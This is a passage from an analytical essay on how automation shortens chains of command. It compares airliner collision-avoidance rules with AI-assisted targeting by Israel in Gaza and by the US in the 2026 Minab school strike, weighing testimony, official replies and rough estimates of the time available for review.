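The rule is a deliberate case of command compression. It removes the controller's check, and the pilots, who still fly the manoeuvre, have little time to examine it. Some Airbus aircraft reduce the pilots' role further. 50SkyShades, an aviation news site, reports that Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

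A firm rule to follow TCAS advisories gives protection that one crew's good judgement cannot, because each crew's manoeuvre is safe only if the other crew follows its own advisory. A pilot who departs from an advisory for a sensible reason may still fly into the path of one who obeyed.

The American rules also assign responsibility in advance. According to the FAA manual reproduced in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, controllers are not responsible for standard separation after such a manoeuvre until the aircraft returns to its assigned course and height, they issue new instructions, or the crew reports that the manoeuvre is complete. Under FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Neither provision assigns responsibility for a wrong advisory that a crew obeyed.

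### How often pilots comply

In practice, pilots keep more control than the rule suggests. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, using a year of European radar data that covered more than nine million flight hours. They report in *What's going on up there?* that, by their stricter method, crews followed only 38% of advisories.

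That method measures vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, which is sometimes unfair to crews. They have five seconds to react, and an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet a minute can barely level off in the remaining three at the expected acceleration, let alone descend. A second method, which allows for this, classed 55% of responses as correct, 31% as too weak, 9% as no response and 1% as in the wrong direction, with the rest excessive. But crews correctly followed only about a third of the instructions to climb or descend, compared with about two-thirds of those to level off.

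EUROCONTROL (the European air traffic organisation) and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots and found that crews had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. Seeing the other aircraft gives a pilot independent evidence, but it doesn't show what the other crew is about to do.

Ignoring an advisory appears to reduce vertical separation, though Michalski and Drozdowski had too few cases to settle the matter. In close encounters where TCAS had told a crew to descend, the aircraft passed an average of 393 feet apart vertically when the crew complied (five cases) and 250 feet apart when it did not respond (nine cases). They also found that TCAS was out of service, off, absent or set to give traffic advisories only on about 2% of airline flights in a 14-day sample.

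### ACAS X

TCAS relies on a large set of if-then rules suited to the traffic of the 1990s. In busier skies it produces many unnecessary alerts, and engineers find it hard to change one rule without affecting others. Its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), replaces the rules with a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance.

The airliner version describes an encounter by five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they come too close horizontally, and the previous instruction. The designers assign a large penalty to a collision and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, allowing for random movements by the other aircraft and varying delays by the pilot, to find the expected value of each instruction in each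 situation. In flight, sensor errors leave the exact situation uncertain, so ACAS X chooses the instruction a with the highest value of

Σ b(s) Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over the possible situations s, b(s) is the probability of each, and Q(s, a) is the value in the table. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same height, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which one will end up above.

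The penalties reflect a human judgement about how many unnecessary alerts are worth accepting to prevent a collision. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and the unions of pilots and controllers can examine the design before anyone flies with it. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, 279 scripted test encounters in the air and a nine-month trial across the United States. The chain of command in the cockpit is short partly because many people have already reviewed the instructions the system may issue.

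The FAA has approved the standards for the airliner version, but that version shares a limitation with TCAS that was exposed in January 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, found that TCAS had worked as designed. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision but no instruction to manoeuvre, because TCAS does not issue these below 900 feet during a descent, to limit unnecessary alerts. In simulations described by Wagner, lowering that threshold to 300 feet in ACAS X reduced the risk of a near-collision by more than 90%.

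The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new and existing airliners. In November 2026, American lawmakers agreed in principle to make more aircraft carry receivers for the position broadcasts that ACAS X uses (Noëth, 2026, *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision*).

### Could a targeting system meet the same conditions?

The case for bypassing the controller depends heavily on how narrow the task is. A few numbers describe the encounter, few responses are available, and both aircraft cooperate by transmitting their heights. By contrast, whether a building is a military target depends on who uses it and for what. That use may have changed since the last photograph, and an enemy has good reason to hide it. Someone must then weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Software could take over narrower parts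 of this work, such as checking whether a target's coordinates fall inside the grounds of a listed hospital.

A narrow task also makes errors easier to count. By definition, a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so researchers can compare how often this happens with and without the system. An army could test targeting software on old cases with known answers, or have a separate team investigate a random sample of its proposals. That would give an error rate for some factual questions, such as whether a building was a school. But a strike may destroy the evidence, and lawyers can disagree about whether the expected civilian harm was excessive even when they agree on the facts.

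An army could easily write a rule on whose decision prevails, but copying ICAO's would be a mistake. An unnecessary TCAS manoeuvre usually changes an aircraft's height by a few hundred feet, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board. When a target is doubtful, a wrong strike kills people and waiting often does little harm. One reviewer's objection should therefore stop the strike by default, with exceptions for cases such as troops under fire.

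Recording is the condition armed forces could most easily meet. TCAS broadcasts details of every resolution advisory, and flight recorders let the BFU reconstruct the Tupolev crew's argument to the second. A targeting system could log what each approver saw, what they opened and how long they took.

An air strike would be harder to investigate independently than an airliner collision. Under German law, BFU's only purpose was to prevent further accidents, and Russia, Bahrain, Switzerland and the United States all took part in its inquiry. After an air strike, the investigators often belong to the force that carried it out, much of the evidence is secret, and the enemy may control the site.

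## Israeli target lists in Gaza since October 2023

Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza often had more time to decide than a Patriot crew or an airline pilot, because a man asleep at home seldom threatens anyone within seconds. Yet one of them has said that he spent about 20 seconds on each name a computer proposed. The Israeli military says its rules require an independent examination of every target.

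The war began on 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. Israel responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 people killed, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). A month earlier, Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000.

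### From a score to a strike

Much of the public evidence comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. For *Lavender*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets during the war. They described a system called Lavender, which marked people. Another system, the Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew), proposed buildings.

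The AI Incident Database's *Lavender* (2024), a copy of Abraham's report in a public archive of harms linked to AI, gives the officers' account of each stage. The Lavender system used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it searched the population for people with similar traits. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise someone's rating in such a system, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phones or addresses.

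People chose the rating at which someone became a potential target. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the list reached 37,000 names at its peak, but the number kept changing with the threshold. When targets ran short, officers attacked at a lower threshold, because superiors "really shouted at us" for more targets. At times the list included police officers and civil defence workers, under a broader definition of a Hamas operative. Another source said the training data had also included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to mark civilians who communicated in similar ways.

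In earlier wars, an officer who wanted approval to kill someone at home had to cross-check the evidence that he was a senior Hamas member, find his address and contact details, and find out when he was there. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army began letting officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had marked someone. Intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases.

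For supposed junior militants, the only remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Hearing the target's voice was enough. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens" a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted a targeting officer when a marked man entered his family's home. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to track, and one source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A strike could then go ahead if the number of civilians it was likely to kill was within a set limit. For a junior militant, the limit was 15 according to one source and 20 according to another, and officers applied it without weighing the individual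 case. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again.

+972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence to describe the Gospel, a system that processed large amounts of data and recommended sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected militants. One former officer said that a human eye "will go over the targets before each attack" but need not spend long on them. In 2019 the army created a Targets Administrative Division, with hundreds of staff, to produce targets faster with AI. A member of the division described working from a checklist, with "no time to delve deep into the target", and said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the division's system had produced 100 new targets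 a day in 2021, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

### The order of 7 October

Within hours of the Hamas attack, the military also changed who could approve a strike. Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* summarises a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which found that an order authorised mid-ranking officers to strike a wide range of military targets even when doing so risked killing up to 20 civilians. Officers could now attack rank-and-file fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the fighters were alone outside. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*. Country News adds that the military removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few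 occasions the high command approved strikes that endangered as many as 100 civilians.

American commanders fighting Islamic State, the jihadist group in Iraq and Syria, had less authority to approve strikes expected to kill civilians. Abraham cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, who said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from procedure and that he had needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. The usual limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level enemy commander was zero.

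The order let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and it also loosened the standard for approval. Under the looser standard, an officer who examined a file thoroughly could approve a strike that his superiors would once have refused.

The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, reported that the Israeli army told the Times it had changed its rules of engagement but had followed the law. The Times used data from the conflict monitor Airwars to show the effect of the change. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* mentions 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count doesn't show which of those strikes began with a machine's proposal.

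### The military's reply

The Israeli military told the Guardian that some of the claims about Lavender were baseless and that others rested on a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. The AI Incident Database reproduces the statement as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

The military said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that the database does not list confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that information systems only help analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and any further Israeli restrictions.

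The military said that its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian casualties for each target individually, not by category. It said that commanders judge whether a strike is proportionate from the information they have beforehand, and that the army chooses a suitable munition, uses precision-guided weapons in a clear majority of strikes and does not attack when the expected harm would be excessive. It also said that Hamas puts fighters and equipment among civilians, whom it uses as human shields. The military denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes and said that it investigates exceptional incidents.

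Much of this reply concerns what analysts must do, while the officers described what they did. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024), a war crimes researcher, uses that difference to reconcile the two accounts. He suggests that the army developed the tools to help analysts, but that in the rage and haste after 7 October the tools became a way of validating targets. He notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second check. He also cites two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the software contributes only at a very preliminary stage. In their account, legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine its recommendations in a "target room". Mimran says these reviewers sometimes send recommendations back.

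The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the evidence. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Col. Yoav", who commanded Unit 8200's data science and AI centre. The colonel described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The lecture shows that the army had software for ranking people in the way Abraham's sources described, but it does not establish how officers used Lavender in 2023.

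In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Noah Sylvia of the British defence institute RUSI argues that calling the software a "database" would not remove the problem, because analysts would still need to know how it connects a person to a militant group and how reliable that connection is. Sylvia thinks automation bias, pressure for numbers and fatigue would all explain hurried checks.

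### How much checking was possible?

If officers checked each of the 37,000 names once, for 20 seconds, the whole list would take about 206 hours of work. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working 12 hours a day could finish in a little over 15 days.

These sums are based on a fixed peak list, although the list kept changing, and the old procedure may have taken much longer than half an hour. The army may also have had no analysts to spare. But the Targets Administrative Division alone had hundreds of staff, so a longer check seems possible. B.'s own figures also suggest this, since 60 names a day at 20 seconds each would have taken him 20 minutes, though other duties may have filled the rest of his shift. One source who defended the practice described it as a choice, saying of a junior militant that "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

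If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000, the list wrongly included about 3,700 people. If spending half an hour checking each name had caught half of these errors, it would have taken ten hours of work for every person removed. Checking only that the target was male could catch very few errors, because a man the software had marked by mistake would pass. B. said a common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family.

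The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names (Abraham says only "several hundred"), sampling error alone means the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. The sample was checked for links to Hamas, so the check may have missed phones that later changed hands, and it is weak evidence of the error rate among names added when officers lowered the threshold. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Sylvia notes that, according to Abraham's report, the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, which would have removed its best means of learning how often it had killed the wrong person.

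Elliott makes a similar calculation for military lawyers. Mimran estimates that at most about 50 served in the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott infers that perhaps ten could work on targets at any one time. He uses a figure of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, from Israeli air force announcements, and finds it implausible that so few lawyers could review them diligently. The military spokesman's figures in +972 Magazine are lower, at 2,687 in the first five days. The table assumes that ten lawyers were always on duty and did nothing else, and that each target had one reviewer.

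| Period | Targets struck | Targets per hour | Lawyer's time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 hours (Elliott) | 3,600 | 36 | 17 minutes |
| First five days (+972 Magazine) | 2,687 | 22 | 27 minutes |
| First 35 days (+972 Magazine) | 15,000 | 18 | 34 minutes |

Seventeen minutes is a short time to decide whether killing one man justifies the likely deaths of his neighbours, but it is about 50 times as long as B.'s 20-second check. The table leaves out proposals that lawyers refused, which would also have taken up their time. For some long-known sites, though, they may only have needed to update an old file. The number of strikes therefore makes thorough legal review doubtful but doesn't rule it out. The evidence for the 20-second check is the officers' testimony.

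A former military lawyer named Cox, replying to Elliott, objected that armies do not have to send every file to a lawyer. Cox had taken part in thousands of such reviews and considered them good practice when time allowed, but preferred to train commanders well enough to spot problems and ask for advice. The point about lawyers is fair, but it is less reassuring if the analyst has checked only a voice and the commander is comparing a predicted number of deaths with a fixed limit. Sylvia suspects that legal advice, too, may have amounted to ticking "yes" or "no" against that limit.

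Cox and Elliott also disagree about Fire Factory, another Israeli system, which according to Mimran and Dahan both develops targets and analyzes how to strike them. Elliott considers it dangerous to combine these tasks, because the staff who choose the weapons should not also decide whom to kill. Cox replies that intelligence and operations staff work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. The two staffs could work together and still keep review independent if someone other than the proposer examined the evidence about the target. It is unclear from the descriptions of Fire Factory whether anyone does.

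### Separating the software from the orders

The order loosening authority to approve targets took effect on 7 October, and Abraham's sources said the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks later. This gap makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the two changes. By the fourteenth day, according to +972 Magazine, the bodies counted in Gaza included 1,903 children and about 1,000 women. Hasty approval of Lavender's names under the later policy cannot explain those deaths.

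The military classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days as "power targets", a category that included high-rises, universities and banks. Sources told +972 Magazine that the military bombed these targets to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The Gospel may have helped to find such buildings, but people decided to bomb so many of them.

The chronology is not entirely clear. An officer whom Abraham calls E. said that the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after the first week or two, mainly to save munitions. If so, the bombing was ending just as the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Other sources describe the list growing for weeks afterwards.

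Software's clearest contribution was supplying names. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so officers could not have listed tens of thousands of them by the old method. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within weeks. In 2023 it struck an average of about 430 a day for 35 days. The army had permission to bomb any Hamas fighter at home, but without the software it could not have named or found many of them.

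Ben Daniel goes further, arguing that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI. He cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When told the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that it bring down buildings. The exchange shows strong pressure to find more targets, which software could relieve. But it also suggests the government might have accepted heavy bombing with few or no approved targets. Ben Daniel's argument is therefore more convincing for strikes on junior militants in their homes than for the destruction of high-rises.

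No calculation can neatly divide the deaths between the software and the order, because each multiplied the other's effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software produced four times as many names and the order let officers approve three times as large a share of them. Strikes would rise twelvefold, whereas the software alone would have raised them fourfold and the order alone threefold.

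The causes of the lost human steps are easier to identify. If the officers' accounts are accurate, command compression removed the analyst's examination of the raw intelligence, because the army trusted Lavender's score and kept only a check that could detect one kind of error. Delegation removed the higher commander's approval. The weighing of each strike became largely nominal because an order set a fixed limit on civilian deaths, though the limit also helped officers keep up with the lists.

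B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and everyone in the unit, including him, had lost people on 7 October. A score may well be steadier than a grieving analyst, but people under the same strain set Lavender's threshold, lowered it when targets ran out and decided how many civilians could die with each targeted man.

### Later testimony and missing records

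In September 2026 the documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, brought more testimony. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the Guardian produced the film, which draws on earlier reporting and on testimony from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military and intelligence services. In the film, the directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), describe the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional.

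The film's 24 witnesses are more persuasive than the 2024 report's six, but the two sources are not fully independent because Abraham worked on both. The Times investigation is better corroboration because other reporters conducted it, and its limit of 20 civilians matches the higher figure that Abraham's sources gave. The investigation supports their account of the loosened rules more than that of the 20-second check.

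Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* points out that Israel condemned the documentary *NAZA* when almost nobody had seen it. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* offered a more specific defence, in an interview about how the army uses AI to assess and reduce harm to civilians. That use is compatible with the officers' testimony, since an army can estimate deaths carefully and still permit many of them.

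Legal critics disagree about how much of the fault lies in the software. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis that found that Lavender itself violates international humanitarian law. Sylvia holds that AI in targeting is not inherently inhumane and that people alone are to blame for the failures, because they decide how to train, test and use it. In his view, a proper check by an analyst could make such a system acceptable, but a better check would not be enough if the harm is built into Lavender.

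By April 2024, according to Abraham's sources, the army had stopped generating junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes. The sources cited American pressure and the need to save bombs. They also said the tracking data had become less useful because most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed and their occupants displaced. None of these reasons involved restoring the analyst's earlier role in examining targets.

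Sylvia thinks outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims about Lavender without access to the army's systems. The most useful records would show the threshold in force each day, how long analysts kept each file open, what evidence they looked at and how many names they rejected. They would also show how many of the 37,000 people the army actually attacked, a number Abraham's sources did not give.

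## American targeting in the Iran war of 2026 and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners were using software that can suggest targets, as Israeli officers had done in Gaza. But the error behind this strike appears to predate the software. The school had once been part of a military base, and the official target database still listed the site as a military facility long after a fence had separated the two.

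### How American forces choose targets

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computers to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* lists the system's three main functions: generating targets, matching them with weapons and assessing the damage after a strike.

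Defense One also describes the usual American targeting sequence, citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options for a particular scenario. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" then matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what various strikes would entail. Planners turn the database into a war plan, which the operations staff use to write air tasking orders for the units that will attack.

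In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article for the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2026) describes how staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

| Stage | Maven's part |
|---|---|
| Commander's request | None described |
| Intelligence database and no-strike list | Combines sources and suggests targets |
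| Weapon matching | Recommends munitions |
| Legal advice | None described |
| War plan | Helps rank targets and plan strikes |
| Air tasking orders | Unclear |
| Damage assessment after the strike | Helps assess the damage |

Maven speeds up the work before and after the lawyer's judgement, but not the judgement itself. When Maven proposes targets and weapons in minutes, the lawyer and the commander become the slowest part of the kill chain, and any pressure to hurry falls on them. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, has said that AI can help his planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

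Target vetting is a further, optional check in which staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, quotes a former senior intelligence official who considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

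### What Claude did inside Maven

Maven also contains Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, but accounts differ on what Claude does. According to The Decoder, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One says that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps to coordinate Maven's other parts, somewhat like a sophisticated interface. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, and that Maven suggests the targets.

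The evidence favours the more modest role for Claude. Defense One points out that Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage existed before language models did. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the number of targets American forces struck in the first 24 hours, so someone may have credited Claude with the whole system's output. Still, Defense One's account is partly inference, and nobody has published the system's records.

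Even a summary can influence a decision, for instance by leaving out the date of a target's photographs, but no published account establishes that Claude summarised the file on Minab.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images that show the two in a single compound in 2013. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. A Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the new entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies an outdoor play area on Google Earth as early as 2017.

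The fullest account of the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry comes from a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article, summarises Bloomberg's findings. Its headline is too simple, since the findings include outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on AI. According to this account, a satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings at the school by 2018.

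An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder adds that the database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

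Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Repeated reviews add little protection if every reviewer reads the same mistaken description. The analyst in 2019 had independent evidence but no way to pass it to the people choosing targets.

Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack. Many of the files contained intelligence several years old. The Pentagon's target-development platform included warnings to verify old intelligence again. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

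An order for an extensive assault came in late February. Erfan cites Bloomberg's finding that American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and that personnel had far less time to finalise targets than in earlier conflicts. People briefed on the investigation into the Minab strike told The New York Times (2026) that CENTCOM officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

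Estimates of the deaths vary. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, including 168 children, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026). An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) said at least 165 civilians died. Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed, and Defense One reported 175 deaths in total. ProPublica cited Iranian health officials who counted more than 165 dead, most of them under 12, and nearly 100 wounded.

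### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, and about 200 people came to work on it. Their job included preventing this kind of mistake. According to ProPublica, their tasks before a campaign included mapping where civilians live and move, and checking and updating the no-strike list. Former staff said that under the plan this work would have started months before the war, as soon as planners received orders to prepare for it.

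Under Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in 2025, the Pentagon cut about 90% of its civilian-protection programme. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that "a handful" of the lost posts were refilled to help with the Iran campaign. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased report on the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supported teams like CENTCOM's. The centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. It also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

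The cut at CENTCOM could have left much less time to check each target. Suppose the team had to check 1,000 targets in the last two days before an attack, with each person working 12 hours a day. Ten people would have had about 14 minutes per target, and one person would have had less than a minute and a half. Starting earlier would have helped more than having a larger team. Over 60 working days of eight hours, ten people would have had nearly five hours per target, and one person would have had almost half an hour. Real lists are longer and keep changing, so the actual times would be shorter.

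A few minutes of checking might have been enough to identify the Minab building as a school. ProPublica notes that maps had marked it as one since at least 2013, and Albergotti, citing Reuters, says the school appeared in Iranian business listings. But Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. The Pentagon's leaders, not Maven, had eliminated that review step by cutting posts.

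It is less certain that the old team would have found the error. Much of the case for the team's value comes from former staff, including Wes Bryant, whom the Pentagon pushed out and who has become a vocal critic of Pentagon policies. The entry also stayed wrong during the years when CENTCOM had more civilian-harm staff. The former staff's best answer is that detailed mapping would have begun only once the military was preparing a campaign against Iran. Opponents of the programme had argued that the laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that further oversight could make commanders hesitate. The ordinary procedures failed at Minab, so this argument is hard to accept unless opponents can explain how those procedures would catch such an error next time.

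### Human error, reliance on Maven or policy?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign, blame human intelligence work. They describe the base as a "deliberate target" that staff had probably selected long in advance and placed on a list built up over decades. They say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for a closer comparison of satellite images by computer, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

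This is probably right about where the error came from, since people put the site in the database and failed to correct it. It explains less well why the error survived the final reviews, or why planners attempted so many strikes in one day. Albergotti also suggests that AI would be unlikely to make such an error because it can take in much more information than human-led systems. That may be true of software that is given a current image and asked to compare it with an old one, but Maven was already in use and, by Bloomberg's account, did not flag the problem.

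Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times give some reason for caution about the software's ability to recognize objects. Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. But these figures are dated and measure object recognition, while the useful clues at Minab were a fence, an entrance and a playground. They are therefore weak evidence of whether current software could have spotted the school.

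Bloomberg's findings focus more on how people used Maven. The system helped staff build and vet proposed target lists in minutes rather than the hours it once took. Some CENTCOM personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they showed automation bias and, like the Patriot tactical director in Hawley's account, relied on a check that did not exist.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This is compatible with the inquiry's reported findings, since software can work as its maker intended while its users depend on it for something else. But the reply leaves open what Palantir and the Pentagon had told those users about the system's limits, which would matter a great deal in deciding who let the misunderstanding arise.

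CNN's sources complicate the idea that people trusted the machine. If the platform warned officers that intelligence was old and they went ahead anyway, they had less reason to believe that someone or something had already verified it. Both accounts could be true. The warnings may have covered only the age of a file, while staff expected Maven to detect contradictions inside it. The people who expected this may also not have been the ones who bypassed the warnings.

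The number of warnings also matters. Suppose 800 of 1,000 files were old enough to trigger one. An officer could not have told from the warning alone which few sites had changed use, and spending half an hour on each file would have taken 400 hours. The officer would have needed more analysts, more time or a shorter list of targets. Bypassing the warnings looks reckless, but it also seems to be what people do when their superiors have fixed the date and number of strikes.

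More than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous, told ProPublica that President Donald Trump and his aides had lowered the level at which officers could authorise lethal force, broadened the categories of targets and fired inspectors general. Hegseth also dismissed the military's top lawyers. These changes show a general preference for fewer restraints, but no published account gives the rank of the person who approved the Minab strike, so it is impossible to tell whether delegating authority removed a review by a more senior commander.

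The staff cuts and the pace of the assault bear more directly on Minab. Because Washington and its ally started the war and buildings can't move, planners could have held back any target with an old file until someone had checked it. The Patriot crews in Iraq had no such choice. Cooper's argument for speed is that American forces can move faster than an enemy can react. This has some force even for a naval base, because ships and commanders can leave once the bombing starts, but much less for a particular building that nobody had examined recently.

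Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. The military had therefore lost some of its human capacity for targeting before Maven arrived and before Hegseth's cuts.

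Minab is at most a partial case of command compression. No one has shown that the mistaken target originated with a machine, and staffing cuts removed the review by civilian-harm specialists. The definition fits better at the stage where Maven assembled target lists, because some staff relied on it to find errors in them and no longer checked the old entries themselves. Maven's effect on the pace of strikes is more certain. Without it, planners could easily have chosen the same site from the same database, but they would have struggled to prepare 1,000 strikes for a single day and might have had longer to examine each one.

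### The inquiries

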